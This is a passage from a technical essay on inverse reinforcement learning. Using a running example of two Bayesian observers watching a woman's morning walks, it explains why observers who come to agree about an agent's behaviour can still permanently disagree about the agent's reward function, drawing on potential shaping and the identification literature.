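$$\frac{p_A(R \mid h_t)}{p_A(R' \mid h_t)} = \frac{p_A(R)}{p_A(R')} \cdot \frac{P_R(h_t)}{P_{R'}(h_t)} = \frac{p_A(R)}{p_A(R')}$$

Some philosophers regard this preservation of ratios as the essence of conditioning. Ann's odds on $R_1$ over $R_2$ are 12 times Bob's at the start and remain so after any number of mornings.

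*The posteriors tend to the conditional priors.* Since the odds within each class are fixed, the posterior splits into a part that the record can change and a part that it can't:

$$p_A(R \mid h_t) = p_A([R] \mid h_t)\; p_A(R \mid [R])$$

Let $C^*$ be the class of the true reward function, and suppose that the record reveals it, so that both observers' probabilities for $C^*$ tend to 1. Ann's posterior then differs from her prior conditioned on $C^*$ by exactly $1 - p_A(C^* \mid h_t)$ in total variation, and the same goes for Bob. By the triangle inequality, the distance between their posteriors can't differ from the distance between their conditional priors by more than the sum of these two errors. The errors vanish, so

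$$d_{TV}\big(p_A(\cdot \mid h_t),\, p_B(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) \;\to\; d_{TV}\big(p_A(\cdot \mid C^*),\, p_B(\cdot \mid C^*)\big)$$

On the tenth morning the errors sum to only 0.006. If the woman kept going left eight times in ten, then by the thirtieth morning the record would be about nine million times as probable under $R_1$ or $R_2$ as under $R_3$, but Ann and Bob would still be 0.55 apart.

The right-hand side depends only on the two priors and the true class. It is zero exactly when the two priors conditional on that class coincide, as they must if the class has only one member. Observers who share a behavioural model, and whose record reveals the class, come to agree about the reward function if the right-hand side is zero. Otherwise they continue to disagree, however much more of the same evidence they see.

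The initial distance between two observers is a poor guide to their final distance. If Ann starts with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and Bob with (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), their distance is 0.6, but they split the class $\{R_1, R_2\}$ in the same proportions and will end up agreeing completely. Now suppose both give $R_3$ a probability of 99%, and Ann divides the remaining 1% as 0.9% for $R_1$ and 0.1% for $R_2$, while Bob does the reverse. They start only 0.008 apart. If the woman then goes left on most mornings, which both thought unlikely, they will end up 0.8 apart, because the record rules out $R_3$ but leaves each observer's split between $R_1$ and $R_2$ unchanged.

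Ann and Bob can work all of this out before the first morning. In the original example, Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that $R_1$ or $R_2$ is true, in which case she and Bob will end up 0.55 apart, and a 20% chance that $R_3$ is true, in which case they will agree. Bob thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Each knows what the other will think in either case, but this gives neither a reason to change their mind now.

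### Where the merging theorem stops

The priors are mutually absolutely continuous, and so are the joint probabilities for reward functions and records. Why not apply the Blackwell–Dubins theorem directly to these joint probabilities and conclude that opinions about rewards also merge?

The likelihood ratio from the theorem's proof makes it possible to see what goes wrong. For pairs, the ratio of Ann's probabilities to Bob's depends only on the reward function: $Z = p_A(R)/p_B(R)$, which is 6 for $R_1$, 0.5 for $R_2$ and 0.4 for $R_3$. Let $Z_t$ be Bob's expectation of $Z$ after the record $h_t$. The distance formula that QuantEcon uses in its proof carries over to posteriors about rewards without any change:

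$$d_{TV}\big(p_A(\cdot \mid h_t),\, p_B(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\,|Z - Z_t|\;\big|\;h_t\big]}{2 Z_t}$$

In the original theorem this goes to zero because $Z_t$ tends to $Z$. Here $Z$ depends on the reward function, which the record may not reveal, so $Z_t$ tends only to Bob's expectation of $Z$ given the entire record. If the woman goes left 80% of the time, $Z_t$ tends to 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, while $Z$ is either 6 or 0.5. The numerator then tends to 0.2 × 4.4 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.76, not zero, and dividing by 2 × 1.6 gives 0.55 again.

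The same calculation extends the limit formula to smooth priors, under which each individual class may have probability zero. Suppose that $p_A$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $p_B$, and let $Z_\infty$ be Bob's expectation of $Z$ given the entire record. Replacing $Z_t$ by $Z_\infty$ in the numerator changes it by at most $\mathbb{E}_B[|Z_\infty - Z_t| \mid h_t]$, which goes to zero by the argument from the original proof, because the record determines $Z_\infty$. The remaining term, $\mathbb{E}_B[|Z - Z_\infty| \mid h_t]$, tends to its value given the entire record, by Lévy's upward theorem. So the distance between the posteriors tends to the distance between Ann's and Bob's opinions given the entire record. If the record reveals the class, these opinions are their conditional priors, because the record has the same probabilities under every member of the class and so carries no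 further information about which member is true. The conclusion now holds with probability 1 under Ann's prior, and under Bob's too if the absolute continuity is mutual.

Ann and Bob come to agree about every event that the record settles, however long it takes, but the record does not settle "her reward function is $R_1$", so the theorem does not extend to values. Nielsen and Stewart's consensus-or-polarization law leads to the same conclusion. It allows a distance to tend only to 0 or to 1, so if a distance converges to 0.55, one of the law's premises must be false. Absolute continuity holds here, so the false premise is that the evidence is complete.

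Suppose instead that Ann's prior is (0.8, 0, 0.2) and Bob's is (0, 0.5, 0.5), so that each rules out the other's favourite explanation for going left. Their probabilities for the two classes are the same as before, so every forecast in the table is unchanged and their predictions merge just as fast. Predictions merge here because merging requires absolute continuity only between their probabilities for the *classes*. But their distance over reward functions now tends to 1, with Ann becoming certain of $R_1$ and Bob of $R_2$.

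Behaviour can still settle some statements about values. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) defines an identified quantity as one that takes the same value at any two equivalent parameters. "A trip to the left is worth 1 more to her than a trip to the right" is true under both $R_1$ and $R_2$, so Ann and Bob will come to agree about it, but not about whether the pleasure lies in going or in coming back.

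Observers who use IRL to understand an agent's motives need the inferred preferences to be the true ones. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this isn't fundamentally necessary if they only want to copy the agent's behaviour.

### Does the record reveal the class?

In the example, agreement about behaviour does become agreement about values, because the woman returns to her front door every second step. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of left turns tends to 0.8 or to 0.3, so the two classes are easy to tell apart. The same reasoning works in any finite environment for the states that an agent with a fixed policy keeps revisiting.

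Convergence fails for choices that an agent makes only once. Suppose the road has no way back, so the woman chooses left or right on the first morning and then stays where she is. A reward function that makes her go left with probability 0.8 is not equivalent to one that makes her go left with probability 0.3, since they give her choice different probabilities. But a single left turn is compatible with both, and she never chooses again. Ann and Bob therefore also keep part of their disagreement about which class of equivalent reward functions is correct.

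Tjalling Koopmans distinguished identification from estimation in 1949. San Martín (2018) explains in *Identifiability of structural characteristics* that questions about identification assume the probabilities of the data are known exactly, which sets aside the problem of estimating them from a finite sample. An endless record of one agent gives observers this knowledge only for situations in which the agent keeps choosing. Observers of many independent agents with the same reward function would also have it for choices that each agent makes once.

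The literature gives no reason to think that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a contrived pair, or that the classes would usually have one member if the reward functions were realistic. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined, and they trace this observation to Stuart Russell in 1998. Economists who infer people's preferences from sequences of choices independently reached a similar conclusion, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. The lecture note adds that the conclusion holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to infinite state and action spaces. Skalse and Abate find the ambiguity under most behavioural models. They analyse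 the models rather than particular algorithms, so a better algorithm that uses the same model cannot remove the ambiguity.

Consistency theorems for inferred objectives fit the same pattern if one reads their premises and conclusions closely. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) present what they believe is the first proof that the posterior in a Bayesian IRL method concentrates as the data grow. Their method estimates the likelihood from earlier tasks with known reward functions, which helps when demonstrations of the new task are scarce, as when each clinician treats few patients. But the posterior concentrates on the equivalence class of the true reward function. Within that class, an exact likelihood would leave the prior's relative probabilities unchanged. Mandyam and colleagues choose a uniform or Gaussian prior depending on the application.

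*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that the posterior concentrates around the true objective itself. One of its premises is that every other value of the unknown parameter can be distinguished from the true one in a set of situations with positive probability. This rules out pairs like $R_1$ and $R_2$, so anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a person's values would first have to establish that premise.

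### "No real difficulty"

Statisticians argued about hypotheses that no data can separate long before anyone tried to infer reward functions. In a 1971 review of Bayesian statistics, Dennis Lindley remarked in passing that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". This is also the most natural objection to the argument so far. If Ann's prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities sum to 1, she always has a proper posterior. She can give $R_1$ a probability of 75% and calculate whatever she likes from that. Non-Bayesian statisticians are worse off because, as San Martín notes, an unidentified parameter has no unbiased or consistent estimator.

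Wechsler, Izbicki and Esteves illustrated the Bayesian side in 2013 with a search for a missing plane, an example that San Martín examines critically and that makes the objection more appealing. Suppose the plane went down in one of three regions, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that a search of the first region would find a plane there 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probabilities become 17%, 50% and 33%. Regions two and three are not separately identified, because the result of searching region one is equally probable whichever of them holds the plane. Yet the searchers have learned something useful about both and know where to look next.

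All of this is right, but the factorisation above shows that part of the posterior is still the prior. The search raised the probability of "region two or three" from 50% to 83%. Region two is still one and a half times as probable as region three, as it was before the search, and a thousand further searches of region one wouldn't change that ratio. Likewise, Ann's 75% for $R_1$ combines the probability of the class, which the record has raised close to 1, with a 3-to-1 split within the class, which comes from her prior. It would be a mistake to report the 75% as what she has learned about the woman from ten mornings of observation.

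Statisticians at first disagreed about whether identification involved the prior, the likelihood or the posterior, according to the history *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*. In 1974 Joseph Kadane argued that "identification is a property of the likelihood function" and is therefore the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. The equivalence classes support his view, since their definition uses only $P_R$ and not $p_A$ or $p_B$. Philip Dawid's 1979 paper on conditional independence put the idea in a form that Bayesians could use directly. In his version, once one knows the identified part of a parameter, the data are independent of the rest. Here, this means that once Ann knows the class, she can learn nothing more about the reward function from the record. San Martín and González cite work that finds Dawid's definition equivalent to a lack of identification in the likelihood,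 which is the sense Kadane meant.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepts that a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but warns that the data will be uninformative about some quantities, whose prior and posterior distributions are therefore identical. The woman's walks changed both observers' probabilities for $R_1$ because $R_3$ had no counterpart. If we add one, $R_4$, that differs from $R_3$ in the same way that $R_2$ differs from $R_1$, and Ann holds 3-to-1 odds on the simpler version in each class, then her probability that the walk back from the left has a reward of 2 is 25% before the first morning and 25% after every possible record, so the data are uninformative about that reward in Poirier's sense.

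Florens and Simoni, like Poirier, distinguish two senses in which data can be uninformative. Given the class, the data are always uninformative about which member is the true one. If the class is not given, the data can still shift an observer's beliefs about an unidentified quantity if the observer's prior links it to something identified. Bob's probability for $R_1$ doubled in this way. The shift is legitimate, but it isn't evidence for $R_1$ over $R_2$, because his probability for $R_2$ doubled as well.

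San Martín and González give an example with the same structure as the woman's walks, in which two of three hypotheses give identical probabilities to the data. They conclude that it isn't worth calculating separate posteriors for those two, and that a single combined hypothesis should replace them. They think that when the parameters are supposed to mean something, a Bayesian analysis without identification provides only "illusory solutions". They also describe a case in which such a solution could do harm. The share of people who test positive for a disease depends on how common the disease is and how accurate the test is. If 20% of people are ill and the test is right 90% of the time, for the ill and the healthy alike, then 26% will test positive. If 10% are ill and the test is right 80% of the time, 26% will again test positive. With no better test to check against, two doctors with different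 opinions about the test can see the same million results, each have a proper posterior, and forever disagree by a factor of two about how many people are ill.

Their advice to merge the hypotheses is sound for anyone reporting what the data have shown, but it goes too far as a general rule. Florens and Simoni list good reasons for keeping a parameter that the data can't fully determine. It may be the natural place to put relevant prior information, or the loss from a decision may depend on it. If Ann knows the woman's friends and has heard her complain about the gym, Ann's odds on $R_1$ over $R_2$ reflect real knowledge that she didn't get from watching the front door, and merging the hypotheses would waste it.

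Could a prior do more than this, and make $R_1$ identifiable after all? Only by excluding the alternatives, according to San Martín and González. Their example is a measurement whose average is the absolute value of an unknown number, so that the data reveal the number's size but not its sign. A prior that strongly favours positive numbers leaves the sign unidentified. A prior that gives negative numbers a probability of exactly zero makes it identified, but they call such restrictions dogmatic. (Florens and Simoni do find some infinite-dimensional models in which an ordinary prior makes a quantity identifiable without this kind of exclusion. In those models the quantity is a feature of the distribution from which the identified part was drawn, and a sufficiently detailed sample reveals it.)

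A more practical version of Lindley's view appears in *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. It holds that with proper priors "everything's a little bit identified", and that with finite data nothing is completely identified. It therefore recommends developing quantitative measures of the prior's role rather than arguing over definitions. With limited data, the boundary between identified and unidentified can be blurry. Two reward functions that imply going left 80% and 80.1% of the time are distinguishable in principle, but Ann and Bob may not live long enough to distinguish them. The limit formula is a measure of the kind the post recommends. It separates temporary disagreement from permanent disagreement, and the observers can compute the permanent part from their priors alone.

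The formula has close precedents for a single observer. San Martín and González show that, with independent observations, the posterior expectation of any parameter tends to its prior expectation given the identified part. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove a stronger result for a large class of economic models in which finitely many numbers determine the probabilities of the data. The proof, in their *Supplement to Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, shows that the distance between the whole posterior and the prior conditioned on the estimated values of those numbers goes to zero. Applying this idea to both Ann and Bob and comparing the results gives the limit formula for the two of them.

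Moon and Schorfheide also show that the posterior can be a misleading summary of what the data allow. The identified set is the set of parameter values that fit the probabilities of the data, which here is $\{R_1, R_2\}$. A non-Bayesian confidence set covers the estimated identified set and extends somewhat beyond it. A Bayesian who reports the smallest set containing most of her posterior probability will leave out parts of the identified set, even with unlimited data. Suppose Ann and Bob each report the smallest set to which they give at least 70% probability. From the tenth morning on, Ann's set contains only $R_1$ and Bob's contains only $R_2$. As long as she keeps going left on about 80% of mornings, their sets will never overlap.

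## Which values can behaviour not tell apart?

Ann and Bob considered only three reward functions, two of which were equivalent. If they had allowed every possible reward function, each equivalence class would have been infinite. The members of each class depend on the behavioural model, so we assume for now that both observers know the right one.

### An agent who never makes mistakes

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the class in 2000 for an agent who always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each state, which the agent collects on arrival. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities if the agent takes action $a$ everywhere, and $P_\pi$ the matrix if it follows its policy $\pi$. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the theorem as follows: $\pi$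 is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

in every component. The vector $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ lists what the agent collects from each state onwards, so the inequality means that no single departure from the policy ever pays.

Now suppose the woman from the example walks left every morning. Both walks lead back home, so everything that happens after the walk cancels, and the theorem reduces to $R(\text{left}) \ge R(\text{right})$. Even if the observers watch her for a lifetime, they learn only this inequality and nothing about how much she likes being at home.

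Amin and Singh give three reasons why an optimal policy does not determine the reward function. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. Second, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. They treat rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, as the same incentives in different units. They call these first two kinds of ambiguity "representational". Third, one environment may give the agent too few chances to show what it wants. If a woman always walks left, she might get 5 on the left and 4 on the right, or 5 on the left and −100 on the right. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity "experimental", because watching the agent in other environments can reduce it.

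The constant reward is less of a problem for Ann and Bob than this suggests. Amin and Singh allow an indifferent agent to do anything, so no record of behaviour can rule out indifference. They therefore don't require an algorithm to recognise it, because any algorithm guaranteed to do so would misjudge some agents who do care. But Bayesian observers need a likelihood, so they must assume something about how an indifferent woman would choose. If they assume she would pick a direction at random, ten left turns in a row have a probability of less than one in a thousand, and indifference soon becomes implausible. It remains plausible only if they think an indifferent woman might keep turning left out of habit.

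Rescaling also stops being harmless once the agent makes mistakes at a known rate. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = \ln 4$, a woman with reward function $R_1$ goes left 80% of the time. If all her rewards were twice as large, she would go left 94% of the time. (An observer who didn't know $\beta$ would learn only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards.)

Adding a constant, however, does not change behaviour under the Boltzmann rule. It is the simplest case of a much larger family of changes that leave behaviour the same.

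### Potential shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. They wanted to give learning machines extra rewards along the way without changing which policy was best. One picks any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and then changes the reward for every step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole path, nearly all of this cancels. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state on arriving there and loses the same amount on leaving. Only the potential of the starting state remains, because the agent never arrived there:

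$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

So whatever the agent does from state $s$ onwards, its total reward changes by $-\Phi(s)$. All the action values in that state move together, $Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and the best action stays the best. The Boltzmann probabilities don't change either, because the shift is a common factor that drops out:

$$\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a) - \beta\Phi(s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a') - \beta\Phi(s)}} = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

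$R_2$ comes from $R_1$ in this way, with a potential of −2 at the left stop and 0 everywhere else. The reward for walking left changes from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the reward for walking back changes from 0 to 0 − (−2) = 2. The woman gets 1.8 less on the way out and 2 more one step later, which is worth 1.8 after discounting.

The choice of −2 is arbitrary. With a potential of 10 at the left stop, the walk left has a reward of 10 and the walk back has a reward of −10, which would fit someone who loves the walk out and dreads coming home. One can choose the potential to give the walk left any reward, positive or negative, as long as the reward for the walk back offsets it. A potential of −10 in every state adds −9 + 10 = 1 to the reward for every step, so constant shifts are also a kind of potential shaping.

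### Why shaping is the only ambiguity for some agents

Two reward functions that don't differ by a potential often produce the same behaviour in exactly optimal agents, as in the example of the woman who gets 4 or −100 on the right. They essentially cannot do so in agents whose mistakes depend on the stakes.

The result is cleanest for entropy-regularised agents, which maximise reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their choices. Entropy here measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. The agent's policy has the Boltzmann form with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, but its action values account for its own later randomness, which ordinary Boltzmann choice ignores. The walking woman behaves the same way under both models because she has a real choice only at home.

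Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. Their agent never makes a mistake, but before each choice every option gets a random bonus that only the agent can see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give the same policy if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution with the right scale. So even observers who have settled on this formula can't tell from the record whether the woman enjoys variety or has changing moods.

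**Theorem.** Two reward functions give an entropy-regularised agent the same policy if and only if, for some potential $\Phi$,

$$R_2(s,a) - R_1(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

for every state and action.

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Kang credits the theorem to Magnac and Thesmar's work in economics and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it in IRL terms.

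The argument in the previous subsection proves one direction of the theorem. For the other, suppose two reward functions give an entropy-regularised agent the same policy. Such an agent satisfies $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so $Q_1 - V_1 = Q_2 - V_2$, and $Q_1(s,a) - Q_2(s,a) = V_1(s) - V_2(s)$ for every action. Call this difference $\Phi(s)$. The reward is the action's value minus the discounted expected value of the next state, $R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Subtracting this equation for $R_1$ from the one for $R_2$ gives the theorem. The same steps work for ordinary Boltzmann choice if one uses the optimal values instead.

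The proof also shows that the potential $\Phi(s)$ is how much more reward the agent expects from state $s$ onwards under the first reward function than under the second. Under $R_1$, being at the left stop is worth 2 less than under $R_2$, because the pleasant walk home is missing. So Ann and Bob disagree about how good it is for the woman to be at the left stop. Her choices can't settle this, because whenever she has to choose between being there and being somewhere else, the penalty for the walk also counts. Cao and colleagues consider separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL.

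They also give a formula that generates the whole class. Pick any function $v$ that gives a value to each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Setting $v = 0$ everywhere for the walking woman gives −0.16 for the walk left, −1.16 for the walk right, and 0 for both walks back. These values describe someone who dislikes both walks, but the left one less. Observers might find such a person no less plausible than the woman who enjoys the park. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods implicitly make a similar choice by treating the value function as constant. In effect, these methods assume that the agent cares only about the next reward.

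With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state. The woman's environment has four rewards (two walks out and two walks back) and one independent choice probability, so three numbers are undetermined, one for each of its three states. A richer environment doesn't help by itself. With a million states and two actions in each, a million of the two million rewards are undetermined, even when the observers know the policy perfectly.

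### How the class depends on the evidence

Skalse and Abate turn this into a general way to compare kinds of evidence. Each kind of evidence divides all reward functions into groups, where two reward functions are in the same group if they would produce identical evidence. One kind is at least as informative as another if each of its groups fits inside a single group of the other.

Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on where a step leads as well as on the state and the action, which reveals an ambiguity that is hidden when the reward is written as $R(s,a)$. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, and the woman learns the weather only after she sets off. She might get 1 from walking left whatever the weather, or 2 in the sun and 0 in the rain. The expected reward is 1 in both cases, so her choices are the same. They use the name $S'$-redistribution for a change that moves reward between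 an action's possible outcomes but keeps the average. They prove that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. The same condition holds for entropy-regularised agents, even though they plan differently.

The classes for exactly optimal agents are much larger. To construct any member, one can again choose an arbitrary value function $\psi$. The actions that were optimal before must now achieve $\psi$ exactly:

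$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')] = \psi(s)$$

Every other action only has to be worth less than the best one, by any amount, so the observers couldn't tell a reward of 4 on the right from one of −100. This description assumes that the agent shows every action it considers best. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent shows only some of the actions tied for best, observers can't be sure which actions are optimal.

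An agent who makes Boltzmann mistakes reveals more than one who makes none, because these mistakes are rarer when more is at stake, so their frequency indicates how much is at stake. An agent who slipped on 20% of mornings regardless of what it stood to lose would reveal no more than a perfect one, because observers who knew about the slips could correct for them and recover only the optimal policy.

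Ann and Bob could also ask the woman questions instead of watching her. Suppose they describe pairs of complete, never-ending futures, and she says which one in each pair she would prefer. Her answers, like her choices, are noisy in a known way, so Ann and Bob can also learn how strongly she prefers one future to another. If all the futures begin at home, potential shaping changes the total reward of each by the same amount, $-\Phi(\text{home})$, so the differences between them don't change. These comparisons therefore can't separate $R_1$ from $R_2$, however many she makes. They do separate the weather cases, because she can compare a sunny walk with a rainy one. The table shows which pairs each kind of evidence can separate.

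| Two possible women | Exactly optimal choices | Boltzmann choices | Noisy comparisons of futures that begin at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walk left pays 1, or it pays 2 | no | yes | yes |
| The walk left pays 1 in any weather, or 2 in sun and 0 in rain | no | no | yes |
| $R_1$, or $R_2$ | no | no | no |

Comparisons between futures that start in different places would be more informative. If the woman compared a future that starts at the left stop with one that starts at home, shaping would add 2 to the first and nothing to the second, so her answers would depend on whether she had $R_1$ or $R_2$.

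$R_1$ and $R_2$ describe different values, even though no choice and no answer about a future that starts at home can separate them. Amin and Singh's test for a mere difference in representation, like that between prices in dollars and in cents, is whether two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in *every* environment, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ do not. Suppose a landslide blocks the way back from the left stop, so that anyone who walks there has to stay. A woman with $R_1$ still prefers to go left, because she gets 1 for the walk and loses nothing afterwards. A woman with $R_2$ now prefers not to, because she would lose 0.8 and never get the walk home that made it worthwhile.

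Potential shaping should preserve the best policy in any environment with the same discount factor, but it failed here because $R_2$ leaves out part of the shaping. The potential of −2 at the left stop also gives the step of *staying* there a reward of 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. Nobody could stay there before the landslide, so this reward affected no choice, and the definition of $R_2$ set it to 0. Rewards for impossible steps can always be set freely, which makes them an extreme case of $S'$-redistribution. If we give $R_2$ the missing 0.2 for each step of staying, going left is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 1, exactly as under $R_1$.

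The objection is therefore more persuasive against this repaired version of $R_2$, since no change to the roads could distinguish it from $R_1$. The two would still lead to different choices if the woman's discount factor changed. If she cared only about the next step, she would go left under $R_1$ and right under $R_2$. She would also enjoy the walk left under one reward function but not the other. Whether that is a difference in values depends on whether one takes a reward function to describe what an agent enjoys or only what it would choose.

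### When the agent's beliefs are also unknown

So far Ann and Bob have assumed that the woman knows the true probabilities in her environment. If they also have to infer her beliefs, another ambiguity arises, which decision theorists discussed long before IRL existed.

Suppose the woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays \$1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays \$1 if it stays dry. Ann concludes that the woman thinks rain has a 50% chance and that a dollar is worth 1 to her in any weather. Bob concludes that she thinks rain has only a 20% chance, but that money matters more to her on wet days, when she needs a taxi. In his view, a dollar is worth 2.5 to her if it rains and 0.625 if it doesn't.

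| | Chance of rain | Value of \$1 in rain | Product for rain | Chance of dry weather | Value of \$1 when dry | Product for dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's theory | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bob's theory | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Only the products of probability and utility affect her choices. A ticket that pays $x$ dollars in rain and $y$ dollars in dry weather is worth $0.5x + 0.5y$ under both theories, so she makes the same choices between tickets, and the same mistakes, under both. More generally, if an agent with probabilities $p$ and utilities $u$ maximises $\sum_s p(s)\,u(s, x_s)$, its choices stay the same when $p$ is replaced by any other distribution $q$ that rules out the same states and $u(s,x)$ is replaced by $u(s,x)\,p(s)/q(s)$. A utility that depends on the state can therefore produce the same choices as a different belief.

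Watching the woman learn doesn't help much. Suppose she hears a forecast that is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Her probability of rain rises to 80% in Ann's theory and to 50% in Bob's. In both theories, she now values a dollar paid if it rains four times as much as a dollar paid if it stays dry, because the forecast multiplies the odds of rain by four. If she chooses exactly, her choices still can't distinguish the theories. Boltzmann choices could, because a dollar in rain is now worth 1.25 to her in Bob's theory and 0.8 in Ann's, so Bob's theory predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

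Savage derived unique probabilities from people's bets by assuming that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in 1990 that this still leaves open *which* prizes have a constant value. Suppose a dollar will buy one franc if it rains and four if it doesn't. If the woman's dollars have a constant value, her bets imply a 50% chance of rain. If her francs do, the same bets imply 80%, because a franc is worth a dollar in the rain but only a quarter of a dollar in dry weather. Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni developed theories of choice for people whose utilities depend on the state, and both looked for evidence beyond ordinary bets.

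The same products appear in an MDP. An agent weights each reward $R(s,a,s')$ by the probability it gives to reaching $s'$, so observers who know neither the reward nor the probability can explain the same behaviour by scaling one up and the other down. An agent who avoids a road may think an accident there is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread it.

### What the observers do come to agree about

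With the beliefs and the behavioural model fixed again, Ann and Bob can at least learn the class. Cao and colleagues describe the conditions under which the record reveals it: there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it takes every action with positive probability, as Boltzmann and entropy-regularised agents do. Such an agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The fraction of visits to $s$ on which it takes action $a$ tends to $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the record determines the policy, and the policy determines the class.

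An exactly optimal agent reveals less, because it may never visit some states. Amin and Singh therefore treat a recorded path as only a partial policy. A reward function remains possible if at least one way of completing that policy is optimal under it.

For Bayesian observers with a finite list of candidates, the wrong classes lose out exponentially fast. If the woman goes left on 80% of mornings, the logarithm of the odds on $\{R_1, R_2\}$ against $R_3$ grows on average by

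$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.53$$

per morning, so the odds themselves typically grow by a factor of about 1.7. With a continuous range of candidates, each posterior concentrates on reward functions whose policies are close to the true one, provided that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true class. The policy is a finite table of probabilities, so the failures that Diaconis and Freedman found for infinite-dimensional unknowns don't arise.

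To state what the observers agree on, it helps to choose one representative from each class. Skalse and Abate do this by fixing any policy $\pi$ and mapping each reward function to

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of following $\pi$ under $R$. Two reward functions have the same representative exactly when they differ by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. If $\pi$ is the policy of always walking left, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ both turn into 0 for the walk left, −1 for the walk right and 0 for both walks back.

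In the limit, Ann's and Bob's average rewards for the walk left were 0.55 and −0.44. If they average the representatives instead, both get 0 for the walk left and −1 for the walk right. They agree that going right gives her 1 less reward than going left, but not on whether she enjoys either walk.

Mandyam and colleagues prove convergence to the class without assuming that the observer can calculate the likelihood. The usual Bayesian method needs the optimal action values, which are hard to learn from a few demonstrations. If the observer estimates them with a family of functions that doesn't contain the right one, the likelihood may never become correct. Mandyam and colleagues instead start from $m$ training examples, each consisting of a state $s_j$, an action $a_j$ and the known reward function $R_j$ of the expert who took it. They then estimate the probability of a new observation by

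$$\hat p_m(s,a \mid R) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{K\!\big(d_s((s,a),(s_j,a_j))/h\big)\; K'\!\big(d_r(R,R_j)/h'\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} K'\!\big(d_r(R,R_\ell)/h'\big)}$$

The functions $K$ and $K'$ are bell curves that give more weight to smaller distances, and $h$ and $h'$ set their widths. The observer looks up what experts with similar reward functions did and checks how close that is to the new observation. The observer then multiplies these estimates over all the new expert's demonstrations, and by the prior, to get the posterior.

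The result relies on a lot of outside knowledge. The experts in the training examples have to optimise the reward functions that the observer attributes to them, and the new expert has to relate to its reward function in the same way. Mandyam and colleagues suggest that in medicine the training reward functions could come from the treatment goals that clinicians write in patients' notes, but then the notes have to be accurate. The method also needs many training examples, including some with reward functions close to the true one, because the estimate has no data to draw on elsewhere.

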